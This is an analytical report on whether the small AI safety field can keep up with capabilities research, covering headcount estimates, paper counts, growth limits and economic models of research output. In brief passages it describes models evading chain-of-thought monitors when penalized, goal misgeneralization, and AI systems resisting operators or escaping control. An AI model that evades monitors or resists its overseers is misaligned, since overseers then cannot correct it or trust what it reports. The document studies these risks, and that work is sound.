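# Whether a small AI safety field can keep pace with a much larger capabilities field

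## The two research fields and the race between them

AI safety research is work meant to make AI systems do what their developers intend, to detect when they do not, and to limit the harm. The part that concerns a system's goals is also called alignment research. Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. Both are often done inside the same companies, but capabilities research is a much larger field. Since the early 2000s, some researchers have worried that developers will learn how to build a very powerful AI system before they know how to run it safely.

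Governments now share some of that worry. In May 2026 Singapore hosted a scientific meeting whose stated purpose was to drive investment in safety research so that it "keeps pace with capabilities advancement". More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting research agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

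### What each field does

Matrix multiplication is the arithmetic that takes up most of a neural network's running time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of how AI might speed up its own development, lists designing a more efficient algorithm for it as one way to improve AI, along with writing code for new systems and running experiments to improve them incrementally. Designing such an algorithm is pure capabilities research, because a method with fewer steps would let the same chips train a larger model in the same time, regardless of how the model is then used.

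One example of safety research is an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of the evidence on AI risks. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, always with the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The experiment gave the researchers a clear case of what they call goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills but has learned the wrong goal. It did not give them a better game player. The training scores could not have revealed the problem, because both goals led to the same spot during training.

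The safety field includes more than experiments of this kind. Casper and colleagues divide it into risk assessment, methods for building trustworthy systems, tools for controlling systems after deployment, and "societal resilience", which means preparing the rest of the world for failures and misuse. The last category includes screening orders for synthetic DNA so that an amateur with help from AI cannot buy the parts of a virus.

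The scope of the AI safety field is disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes that a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The paper suggests that many safety researchers would probably agree if asked, but that in practice they use a narrower definition and treat much harm-reducing research as marginal or as part of another subject. The choice of definition affects any estimate of the field's size. Under the broad one, someone who builds filters to keep child abuse material out of training data is doing safety research. That work is clearly useful, but it adds little to the methods for handling a system that acts against its own developers, and the race is mostly about those methods.

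### What would count as a safe plan

A safe plan is a set of methods that lets developers avoid catastrophe when they build and run a system that would be dangerous if misaligned. A misaligned system tends to act against its developers' intentions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for a severe loss of control. The system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has enough access and permissions to do harm. Ordinary capabilities research supplies the first condition, so a safe plan has to address the other two. Alignment research tries to prevent the propensity. The alternative, called AI control, assumes the system may have the propensity and relies on monitoring, restricted permissions and means of stopping it.

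*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes alignment with the developer as sufficient but not necessary for control, since adequate safety measures might also contain an unaligned system. But measures that contain one system may fail on a more capable one, and researchers dispute whether any measures could contain a highly capable system. A plan that is safe at one level of capability may therefore become unsafe as capabilities rise.

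Any single safety method falls well short of a plan. For example, many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and one safety technique is to monitor that text for signs of misbehavior. This catches some misbehavior, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that when developers penalize what they find, the model can produce outputs that evade the monitor while the underlying problem remains. In February 2026 the report still described alignment in general as an open scientific problem and the field of AI control as nascent.

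Safety research also has an unusual standard of proof. Ordinary AI research shows what a system can do, and succeeds if average performance is good. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), safety research has to show what nobody can make a system do, and has to bound the worst case. If a model behaves well in 99.9% of trials, safety researchers are most interested in the other 0.1%.

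### Two dates

The safety field wins the race if a safe plan is ready and in use (date S) before someone builds the first system that could cause a catastrophe without such a plan (date D).

The safety field only needs to finish a safe plan before the capabilities field builds a dangerous system. It can do this even if it publishes less, discovers less and employs fewer people. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a safe plan takes 5,000 researcher-years and 1,000 people are working on it, while a dangerous system takes 200,000 researcher-years and 20,000 people are working on that. If everyone's work simply adds up, the plan is ready in five years and the dangerous system in ten, so the safety field finishes five years ahead despite being outnumbered twenty to one. If the safe plan took 15,000 researcher-years instead, the same 1,000 people would finish it in fifteen years, five years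 after the dangerous system.

The ratio of researchers cannot settle the question without the size of each task, and nobody knows the size of either. D may not be obvious when it happens. Experts disagree about which combination of capabilities would be enough for a loss of control, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the difficulty of setting thresholds among the main gaps in the evidence. S is no easier to identify, since a plan can look adequate until a system defeats it. It is therefore sensible to ask for a probability that S comes before D.

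The definition of S requires a plan to be in use, so a plan that exists only in a research paper does not count. Casper and colleagues observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, had the developers adopted them. There is also more than one developer, which creates what Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, calls the stability problem. If one group builds a system that respects human values, that does nothing to make a rival's system respect them. Nielsen adds that small teams with modest resources can often outdo, a few years later, what once took an enormous team. On this view, the plan has to reach each developer before that developer reaches the dangerous level, which makes S later than the date of the scientific breakthrough, possibly by years.

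### Where the question came from

The idea that the order of inventions matters is older than the current AI industry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. Bostrom argued that bans are unreliable, because somebody will probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial potential, and for a few technologies, such as self-replicating nanobots, a single violation could end humanity. But people have some influence over how fast different technologies develop, and so perhaps over which comes first. Bostrom therefore advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies, such as developing defenses against nanobots before many countries can build nanobots, and vaccines and sensors before new biological weapons.

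In that paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to hurry, because it could help against nanotechnology and other dangers. Nielsen suspects few people would put it there now. Bostrom's own emphasis also changed. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he urged that human-level AI wait until someone had worked out how to control the AI that came after it.

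Others have since refined the concept. *Differential technology development*, which Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues believe is the first academic article to set it out in full, describes it as changing the relative timing of technologies to take advantage of the ways they reduce one another's risks. Its model case is low-emission technology, which governments have deliberately pushed ahead of more polluting competitors. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the idea to knowledge in general, calling it "differential intellectual progress". The wiki entry on *differential intellectual progress* adds that a safe advanced AI requires both the ability to build advanced AI and a theory of how to make it safe, while an unsafe one requires only the ability to build it, which capabilities research can provide alone.

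Nielsen raises the serious objection that people often cannot agree which technologies are protective. Many analysts of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" program argued that a shield against nuclear missiles, though it looks defensive, would make a country more tempted to strike first. Some people see geoengineering as a remedy for climate change, while others see it as a new danger. Well-informed people disagree on these questions, and each tends to find the answer obvious. AI research has the same problem, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

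In June 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to work on AI alignment, asked whether slower economic growth would be good news. In that discussion, "Friendly AI" (FAI) meant a powerful AI whose goals are compatible with human welfare, and "Unfriendly AI" (UFAI) meant a powerful AI with any other goals. People now call these "aligned" and "misaligned" AI. Work on FAI corresponds roughly to alignment research, and work on UFAI corresponds to capabilities research. Nobody was trying to build an unfriendly AI, but the UFAI label covered ordinary AI research because Yudkowsky expected that research to produce one unless someone added the missing theory.

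Economic growth funds both safety and capabilities work. Yudkowsky thought it would help unfriendly AI more, partly because he expected safety work to be harder to divide among many people and raw computing power to be less useful for it. If he was right, slower growth would delay unfriendly AI by more than it would delay a solution to the safety problem. He wrote that he would prefer a world in which the default timelines ran out in 2055 to one in which they ran out in 2035. He wanted to know whether a well-meaning person should pass up chances to promote growth, but he did not propose engineering a recession, which he thought would be risky and have very little effect.

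The argument depends entirely on that difference between the fields. If a slowdown halves the speed of both, the hypothetical race above takes ten and twenty years instead of five and ten, and the same side wins. Some people who replied to Yudkowsky made this point. A worldwide slowdown helps only if it slows capabilities research more than safety research, or if safety research needs something that money cannot speed up.

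The goal has also changed since 2013. Yudkowsky had in mind a mathematical theory of how an AI could repeatedly rewrite itself and keep its goals intact. Today, a safe plan may be much less ambitious, such as a workable way to supervise systems that nobody has shown to be friendly. If such a plan is good enough, S could come earlier.

### Doubts about the framing

Some researchers do not think safety research is in a race. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that superintelligent machines would have no built-in drive to preserve themselves. If he is right, few systems are likely to resist their operators, and D may never arrive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that there was still too little evidence to determine whether the capabilities and propensities of existing systems would grow into a risk of losing control. That uncertainty is a reason to assign the danger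 some probability rather than zero.

The race may also have no identifiable end, because people could lose control of AI gradually. Early writing on AI safety mostly treated loss of control as a threshold, with a sufficiently capable system either staying under human control or not. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on how outsiders might detect loss of control from public information, treats it as something that varies in severity and speed. At the mild end, a chatbot that gets around one of its own restrictions is technically out of control. At the other end, some researchers fear that people will slowly lose their influence over society as ordinary AI systems take over more of its work, without any system trying to seize power.

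The two-date picture can accommodate much of this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has a "safety range" (roughly, how capable a system developers can handle safely) and a "capability frontier" (how capable a system they can build). Safety research extends the range, and AI research as a whole advances the frontier. The aim is to always keep the frontier inside the range. Each level of capability then has, in effect, its own pair of dates, and safety can win at one level and lose at the next. This fits the fact that safe plans expire, but it fits the slow erosion of human influence much less well, because no method that a developer applies to a single system would obviously prevent that erosion.

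### What moves the two dates

S and D depend most visibly on headcount, the number of people who work in each field. They also depend on what economists call returns to headcount, or whether twice as many researchers produce twice as much or, as seems more likely, less than that. The invented example assumed that output grows in proportion to headcount, and a less generous assumption changes how much a twenty-to-one advantage is worth. Serial time is the part of a research program that takes years however many people join, because each step has to wait for the one before.

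The fields differ in more than headcount. Companies can sell new capabilities more easily than the absence of a disaster, and capabilities researchers usually find out sooner whether an idea works. Progress in one field also affects the other. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that unsolved alignment problems will hold capabilities back, since developers cannot make good use of systems they cannot control. In that case D partly depends on S, but each advance in alignment may also bring D closer.

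Two remedies dominated the debate in 2026. One was to have AI systems do safety research, which would bring S forward and make the number of human safety researchers matter much less. The other was to slow capabilities research by law or agreement, which would push D back.

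## How many people work on each side, and how fast each side grows

### Counting safety researchers

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, counted about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety research and 500 in non-technical work, including policy, governance and advocacy. Two people working half-time make one FTE. McAleese's count for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

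McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find safety organizations, then estimated the number of full-time equivalent staff at each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published research. Each final figure was, in his words, an intuitive guess. His list of technical safety organizations has about 70 entries, more than half of them groups of five people or fewer. The largest is the UK government's AI Security Institute, with an estimated 50.

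Readers who knew particular organizations thought some of the guesses were too low. An employee of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley estimated that it had 18 technical FTEs, while McAleese had listed 10. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had passed 40, while McAleese had listed 30. Many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese accepted that the list also leaves out university researchers who work on safety without belonging to a safety organization. Some of the non-technical figures are too high. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 FTEs, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

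One reader tried to infer the size of the undercount from McAleese's revisions. The 2022 count put fewer than 50 technical researchers in the field in 2016, and the 2025 count put more than 100 there for the same year. If each new count finds people the last one missed, the next will presumably find more who were working in 2025. The reader concluded that McAleese was undercounting by 50 to 100%, which would make the true number 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a change of method. In the older model, an organization started with one person and grew steadily to its present size, while in the newer one it has its present size from the day it opened. That weakens the inference, but most of the specific corrections to the technical list would also raise the count.

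The new assumption also distorts the growth rate. McAleese's curve for 2010 to 2025 shows technical FTEs growing 21% a year. But the data counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded, and McAleese agrees that this is probably too high. Inflated early figures make later growth look slower. The data has about 50 FTEs in 2015, while a reader who knew the field at the time would have guessed at most 30. Growth from 50 to 600 in ten years is 28% a year, and growth from 30 to 600 is 35%. The true rate is therefore probably above 21%, although the guess of 30 may reflect a stricter definition of the field.

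### Fifteen people or two hundred

The definition of safety work changes the totals far more than any of these corrections do. McAleese put OpenAI's technical safety staff at 15 FTEs. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that about 200 people there work on safety (The Verge, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026).

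Most of the gap between the two figures probably comes from what each man was counting, though OpenAI may also have hired some safety staff in the eight months between them. McAleese included only teams that work full-time on advancing technical safety or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Kolter described a much wider set of teams. Besides the alignment team, it included one that builds guardrails and runs evaluations, one that applies the company's framework for catastrophic risks, one that writes the document describing how its models should behave, and others that carry out investigations.

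A count by team also misses people when a company reorganizes. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment and AGI readiness teams, and Kolter testified that other teams were doing some of the dissolved teams' research. An outsider would have trouble finding that work from team pages.

Both definitions are useful for judging the race. The 15 are closer to the people who would invent a safe plan, while the people who run evaluations and build guardrails would do much of the work to implement it. But Kolter's figure doesn't mean that 200 people are working on how to control a system that acts against its developers.

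Journalists' tallies have the same difficulty. Olson (2026) wrote in a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, from the news digest Mentat, gives the totals as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It adds that the tally leaves "safety" undefined and that the average hides a range from about 200 people at OpenAI to two or three at xAI. If the total includes those figures, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them, compared with McAleese's count of 70.

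### Counting capabilities researchers

Capabilities researchers are harder to count because the leading companies do not publish how many they employ. The available figures are for total staff, and even those conflict. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, which relied mostly on market research firms, put OpenAI at about 7,400 employees in 2025, DeepMind at 6,700 and Anthropic at 2,300. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown warned against the higher estimates for OpenAI, and later reporting supports his warning. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year.

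Comparisons between companies are also rough. Epoch AI's *AI Companies*, a database built from company statements and press reports, is meant to count full-time permanent staff. For Google, it counts only the main AI division, DeepMind. Many of OpenAI's employees are in support roles, and the people who do the same jobs for DeepMind may work elsewhere in Google and not be counted.

Most of these employees are not researchers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the jobs that the companies were advertising in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both, at 31% and 28% respectively, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. These shares reflect the direction of hiring more than the makeup of existing staff. Researchers are probably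 a larger share of existing staff than of vacancies, because both companies employed researchers long before they had much to sell.

The figures for OpenAI alone produce widely different ratios. McAleese's count of 15 safety researchers and the market research figure of 7,400 employees give almost 500 other employees per safety researcher, while Kolter's 200 and a total of 4,500 give fewer than 22. The first ratio is nearly useless because it compares a narrow definition of safety research with everyone on the payroll, including salespeople.

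A fairer comparison uses the same breadth on both sides. In the tally that Mentat reported, all other staff at the four companies outnumber all safety staff by about 28 to one. A narrower comparison counts only researchers. If they make up 7 to 12% of the 11,000 employees, as they do of the job openings, the companies have 770 to 1,320 researchers of every kind. McAleese's strict count has 85 safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and xAI adds two or three. The remaining researchers would outnumber them by between 8 and 14 to one. The real ratio is likely to be higher, because existing staff probably include a larger share of researchers than the job openings do.

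A reasonable range for 2026 is therefore 10 to 30 capabilities workers for each safety worker, which includes the invented ratio of 20 to 1 in the earlier example. The range counts people, not the computing power each side gets, and it overstates the difference in output if each additional researcher adds less than the one before.

The ratios that circulated in 2023 are out of date. One of the best known came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI. He compared about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning worldwide, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300. The safety field has grown since then. The comparison was also always mismatched, because a great many people in machine learning, such as those who train networks to read X-rays, do nothing to bring a dangerous general-purpose system closer.

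### The evidence from conference papers

The comparison looks more hopeful for safety when measured by research papers. The three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and 2026. A project to track the field used a language model to classify every paper by its title and abstract. The model labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety research. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

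| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Other papers per safety paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 299 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 150 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 65 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 23 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 15 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 11 |

The other papers include work on fairness and ethics, and on truthfulness and reliability, which the classification puts in separate categories. The ratio of capabilities papers to safety papers in 2026 is therefore somewhat below 11.

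Between 2023 and 2025, the last two years with complete data, the number of safety papers grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, while the field's headcount grows 21% a year. Papers grew faster mostly because people outside the dedicated safety organizations wrote them. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organization or funder, compared with only 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 with retrievable text. The search for these links missed perhaps a tenth of them, far too few to explain the drop. The typical safety paper of 2026 comes from a university group that McAleese's method would not find.

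The two sources may agree about the size of the field. Suppose a conference paper takes one researcher-year, which is only a guess, and people outside the dedicated organizations wrote the same share of papers in 2025 as in 2026. Their work on the 744 safety papers of 2025 would then come to about 630 researcher-years. Adding that to McAleese's 600 gives a little over 1,200 FTEs, close to the top of the range that his reader inferred from the revisions.

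It is less clear how much of this additional work would help with a dangerous system. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers over the whole period, followed by alignment training methods with 457 and adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them) with 298. All three overlap with ordinary machine learning, so researchers can move into them while changing little except how they describe their work. There are 34 papers on scheming and deception, and nine on AI control in eight years.

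These small numbers partly reflect where people publish. Much safety research appears in preprints, reports and blog posts and never goes to a conference, so finding nine papers on control doesn't mean there were only nine projects. The classifier also labeled papers from their abstracts, and the line between safety and neighboring subjects, such as reducing factual errors, is fuzzy.

A more serious distortion is that companies keep much of their capabilities research secret. This affects *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which used a language model to classify 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 publications from Google DeepMind. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. The decline at Anthropic surprised the author because the company has the strongest reputation for safety. Readers pointed out that Anthropic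 puts many of its safety results on a separate site the analysis had not covered. They also noted that the three companies don't publish most of what they learn about making language models more capable, but remain fairly willing to publish safety work.

The same secrecy affects the conference figures. If companies withhold a growing share of their capabilities results, the safety share of published papers will rise even if nobody moves into safety research. Withheld results cannot explain most of the 25-fold increase, because the number of safety papers itself rose from 9 to 999. But they do mean that the 11-to-one ratio probably understates how much more effort goes into capabilities than safety on the most advanced systems.

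### Whether the gap is widening

A reader of McAleese's post noticed that the safety field seemed to be growing more slowly than the capabilities field, which the reader estimated was growing 30 to 40% a year. The evidence was that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled in size, and that the number of machine-learning papers was doubling roughly every two years.

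The staffing figures alone would suggest growth much faster than 40% a year, since a tenfold increase in four years is 78% a year. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* found that total staff was growing by a factor of 2 a year at OpenAI, 2.4 at Anthropic and 1.4 at DeepMind. Anthropic has since continued at about that pace, reaching roughly 5,000 employees by June 2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026). But these companies have been hiring salespeople faster than researchers, so their research staff must be growing more slowly than their total staff. Conference papers suggest slower growth in the wider field, since the number of papers outside safety grew 33% a year between 2023 and 2025. A sensible middle estimate for capabilities research as a whole is 35% a year, though this may be too low for the few companies closest to building a dangerous system.

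If capabilities research grows 35% a year and safety research grows 21%, the ratio of capabilities to safety research grows by a factor of about 1.116 each year (1.35 ÷ 1.21), or about 1.7 over five years. A ratio of 20 to 1 in 2025 would become nearly 35 to 1 in 2030. Safety research would also have to grow 35% a year to hold the ratio steady.

The safety field's 600 technical FTEs would reach about 1,560 after five years at 21% annual growth, or about 2,690 at 35%. To avoid falling further behind, the field would need to add over 1,100 more researchers by 2030 than it is already on course to add.

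The result is sensitive to both growth rates. The table shows the factor by which the ratio changes over five years. A number above 1 means the safety field falls further behind. The three rates for safety research are McAleese's fitted rate and the rates implied by starting with 50 or 30 researchers in 2015.

| Safety growth per year | Capabilities growth 30% | Capabilities growth 35% | Capabilities growth 40% |
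|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 28% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 35% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

In the conference data, by contrast, the ratio of capabilities papers to safety papers fell from 65:1 in 2023 to 11:1 in 2026. Both trends can be real because they describe different groups. Academic researchers have moved into safety topics very quickly since 2023. The dedicated organizations, which do most of the work on control and dangerous capabilities, have grown more slowly and are probably losing ground to the companies' research staff, or at best keeping pace. Work on a safe plan for a system that resists its developers depends more on these organizations. If the academic newcomers take up those problems, the safety field will have a considerably better chance of keeping pace, even without new organizations.

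Some people think the absolute number of safety researchers matters more than their ratio to capabilities researchers. One of McAleese's readers used a chatbot with web search to find the sizes of large technical projects, such as the Human Genome Project (about 3,000 researchers) and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine (about 2,000). The reader took these figures as a sign that a few thousand talented people can solve a major technical problem. A safety field with 600 technical researchers in 2025 would reach 3,000 in early 2034 if it grew 21% a year, or in early 2031 if it grew 35% a year. If the field already had 1,200 people in 2025, it would reach 3,000 by the middle of 2030 even at 21%.

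This encouraging comparison assumes that the problems are alike. The genome project had a defined end point and a known method, so its managers could divide the work among about twenty centers. Nobody has a comparable plan for alignment. The list also includes no famous failures, although plenty of projects that employed thousands of people have failed. As another reader objected, having too few people would be a much worse mistake than having too many.

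### What limits the growth of the safety field

At 35% annual growth from a base of 600 people, the AI safety field adds a net 210 people in the first year and about 700 in the fifth. It has to train most of them before it can hire them.

The usual route into the field is a fellowship, in which a newcomer works for a few months under an established researcher. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* introduced a dataset of more than 600 people who had completed one. Over 200 of them came from MATS, which pairs fellows with mentors in safety research, and 11 came from a fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Even if everyone in the dataset had become a full-time technical researcher, they would cover less than two and a half years of growth at 35%, and some of them trained for policy work instead. In one analysis, more than a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship, so adding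 up the places on every program overstates the number of new people.

Fellows at training programs like MATS add to the field's research output before they have found jobs. MATS led 48 of the conference papers on safety, more than any other organization in the classification, compared with Google DeepMind's 42. Counting every paper with a DeepMind author raises its total to 107, and researchers at the large companies often mentor work that others lead.

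The harder limit is the number of people who can supervise new researchers. A university can add seats to an introductory course, but learning to do research takes close supervision from someone who already does it well, and the field most needs those people's own research. Suppose, as an invented example, that one safety researcher in five is experienced enough to supervise. For the field to grow 21% a year, each supervisor has to take on about one new researcher annually, and for it to grow 35%, about 1.75. A newcomer may need several years to become a supervisor, so when a field grows quickly, the experienced share falls and each supervisor has to take on still more people.

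Hiring is one reason to expect safety research to grow more slowly than capabilities research. A company improving its models can recruit from the large supply of engineers and machine-learning graduates, many of whom already have the skills it needs. Safety organizations recruit from the same supply, but they also want people who know which safety problems are worth working on, and far fewer people do.

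Most entry programs train researchers, although many people in the field think other roles are more neglected. A new research group needs a leader and someone to manage its staff and money, and experienced people are scarce for both roles. Unless people found and run more organizations that can employ researchers, extra fellowship places produce graduates who compete for the same few jobs.

Money used to be the obvious constraint on AI safety, but the number of people who can give it away now seems to matter more. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety, and expects the total to pass $1 billion a year soon. To distribute $1 billion a year, 60 grantmakers would each have to place almost $17 million on average. Besides reading applications, they also look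 for people who could found new organizations.

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to reach anyone because of the shortage of grantmakers. 80,000 Hours has some reason to stress the shortage, since the article is partly meant to recruit grantmakers and most of the organization's funding comes from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, whose staff it interviewed. But Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving when it was called Open Philanthropy, had earlier agreed, in reply to criticism, that a lack of grantmakers had held back its funding for a year or two. He added that when Open Philanthropy looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

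Both shortages delay growth, but they call for different remedies. More grantmakers would help good research groups that are waiting for an answer, but would do less about a lack of good groups, except by finding and encouraging founders, which takes longer. Open Philanthropy tried to learn which shortage it faced by inviting proposals. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* announced $40 million for technical safety research and described the call as partly an experiment to see how much demand there was. At an assumed cost of $200,000 per researcher-year, $40 million would pay for 200 researcher-years, or a third of McAleese's 600 technical FTEs for one year. Some of the money would go to computing costs, however. The typical project was also to last only 6 to 24 months, so a researcher who left a secure job for one of these grants might need another job or grant within two years.

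The last limit on the safety field's growth is that people leave. Fortune (August 2024) reported an exodus of the OpenAI researchers who worked on keeping future, much more capable systems from causing a catastrophe. Some people who leave a company continue the same work elsewhere, so the field does not lose them. Others may move to capabilities research. This is easy when their employer does both kinds of work in the same building, and a count of team pages would often miss the move.

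The limited evidence on former fellows looks encouraging. An informal analysis in 2025 found that a surprisingly large share still worked in AI safety, and MATS found much the same among its own alumni. But the first analysis used no formal definition of safety work and relied on judging each case by eye. Former fellows who join a large AI company are the hardest to classify, since a job title such as "research engineer" fits either field. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* listed the share still in safety roles after one, two and three years as a question others could answer with its data.

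Even modest losses would considerably increase the number of recruits needed. If 10% of safety researchers left each year (again an invented figure), a field of 600 would have to recruit 270 people in the first year, instead of 210, to grow by 35%. Each of the 120 supervisors in the earlier example would then have to train more than two newcomers that year.

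## How research output depends on the number of researchers

How much the capabilities field gains from having 10 to 30 times as many people depends on how much each additional researcher adds. Economists who study innovation have tried to measure this for decades, and many use versions of the same short equation.

### The research production function

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed the equation to repair a fault in earlier theories, which implied that economic growth would speed up as the number of researchers rose. Rich countries had hired far more researchers, and their growth had not sped up. The equation is:

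dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge in a field, and dA/dt is the rate at which researchers add to it. L is the number of researchers, and the constant δ is the field's general productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how far duplicated effort reduces the value of adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers add knowledge twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so doubling the pace takes four times as many. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call this loss the "stepping on toes" effect. The duplication may be accidental, as when two researchers unaware of each other discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, or deliberate, as when companies race to patent a more powerful chip.

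The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects how easily researchers make new discoveries. Researchers build on earlier discoveries, which raises φ, but they tend to make the easy discoveries first, which lowers it. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers can keep knowledge growing at a constant percentage rate. If φ is between 0 and 1, existing knowledge still helps, but constant percentage growth requires a growing number of researchers. If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder.

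For a race, the important quantity is how long a field takes to reach a given level of knowledge. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, solve the equation, and for a constant number of researchers their solution reduces to:

time = K / L^λ

K depends on δ, φ and the starting and finishing levels of knowledge. A low φ can make the task much longer, but doubling the staff always divides the time by 2^λ. The proportion of time saved by adding researchers therefore depends on λ, while φ affects the size of each task, which is unknown.

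### Estimates of the two exponents

Jones and Williams derived a rough lower bound for λ from studies of industries' returns on research spending. In their model, λ equals the rate of return on research, multiplied by research spending as a share of output and divided by the productivity growth rate. Cautious values of 30%, 2.2% and 1.25% give a λ of about 0.5.

Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled the published estimates and found a lower average, about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher when research was measured by labor, which is the relevant measure for comparing headcounts.

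The best data on software come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Erdil and colleagues compared its improvement with the number of tests its developers ran each day, and estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. This estimate is unusually precise, but its input was the number of tests rather than the number of people, and developers can run more tests without hiring anyone.

The same authors' best estimate of λ for the US economy was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. Research effort and productivity both rose steadily from 1948 to 2014, so the authors could not separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder problems. They calculated that the 67 years of data held only about three years' worth of information for estimating the two exponents separately.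 Jones and Williams's model has the same ambiguity. A λ of 0.25 with a φ of 0.86 fits the historical growth rates exactly as well as a λ of 1 with a φ of 0.46.

Erdil and colleagues also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical solver. Their central estimates of λ ranged from about 1.3 to 2.1, but the 90% interval for computer vision ran from 0.29 to 6.0. Each estimate combined a single figure for the speed of progress with a starting assumption centered on 1, so these results are weak evidence that λ is high.

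Estimates of φ differ even more, partly because economists measure knowledge in different units. *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018) found an average of around 0.8 in the published literature. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues reported values that imply a φ of 0.8 for computer chips but −2.4 for the US economy as a whole. They calculated that American research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. Even in chips, doubling transistor density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

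These values of φ assume that λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, duplication accounts for part of the fall in productivity, and φ for the whole economy rises from −2.4 to −0.7. Ideas would still get harder to find, but much more slowly.

Economists can estimate the ratio λ/(1 − φ) more reliably than either exponent alone. This ratio is the long-run percentage growth in knowledge for each 1% growth in research effort. Jones's *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002) puts it between about 0.05 and one third for the economy. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, and central estimates above 1 for the other kinds of software it covers.

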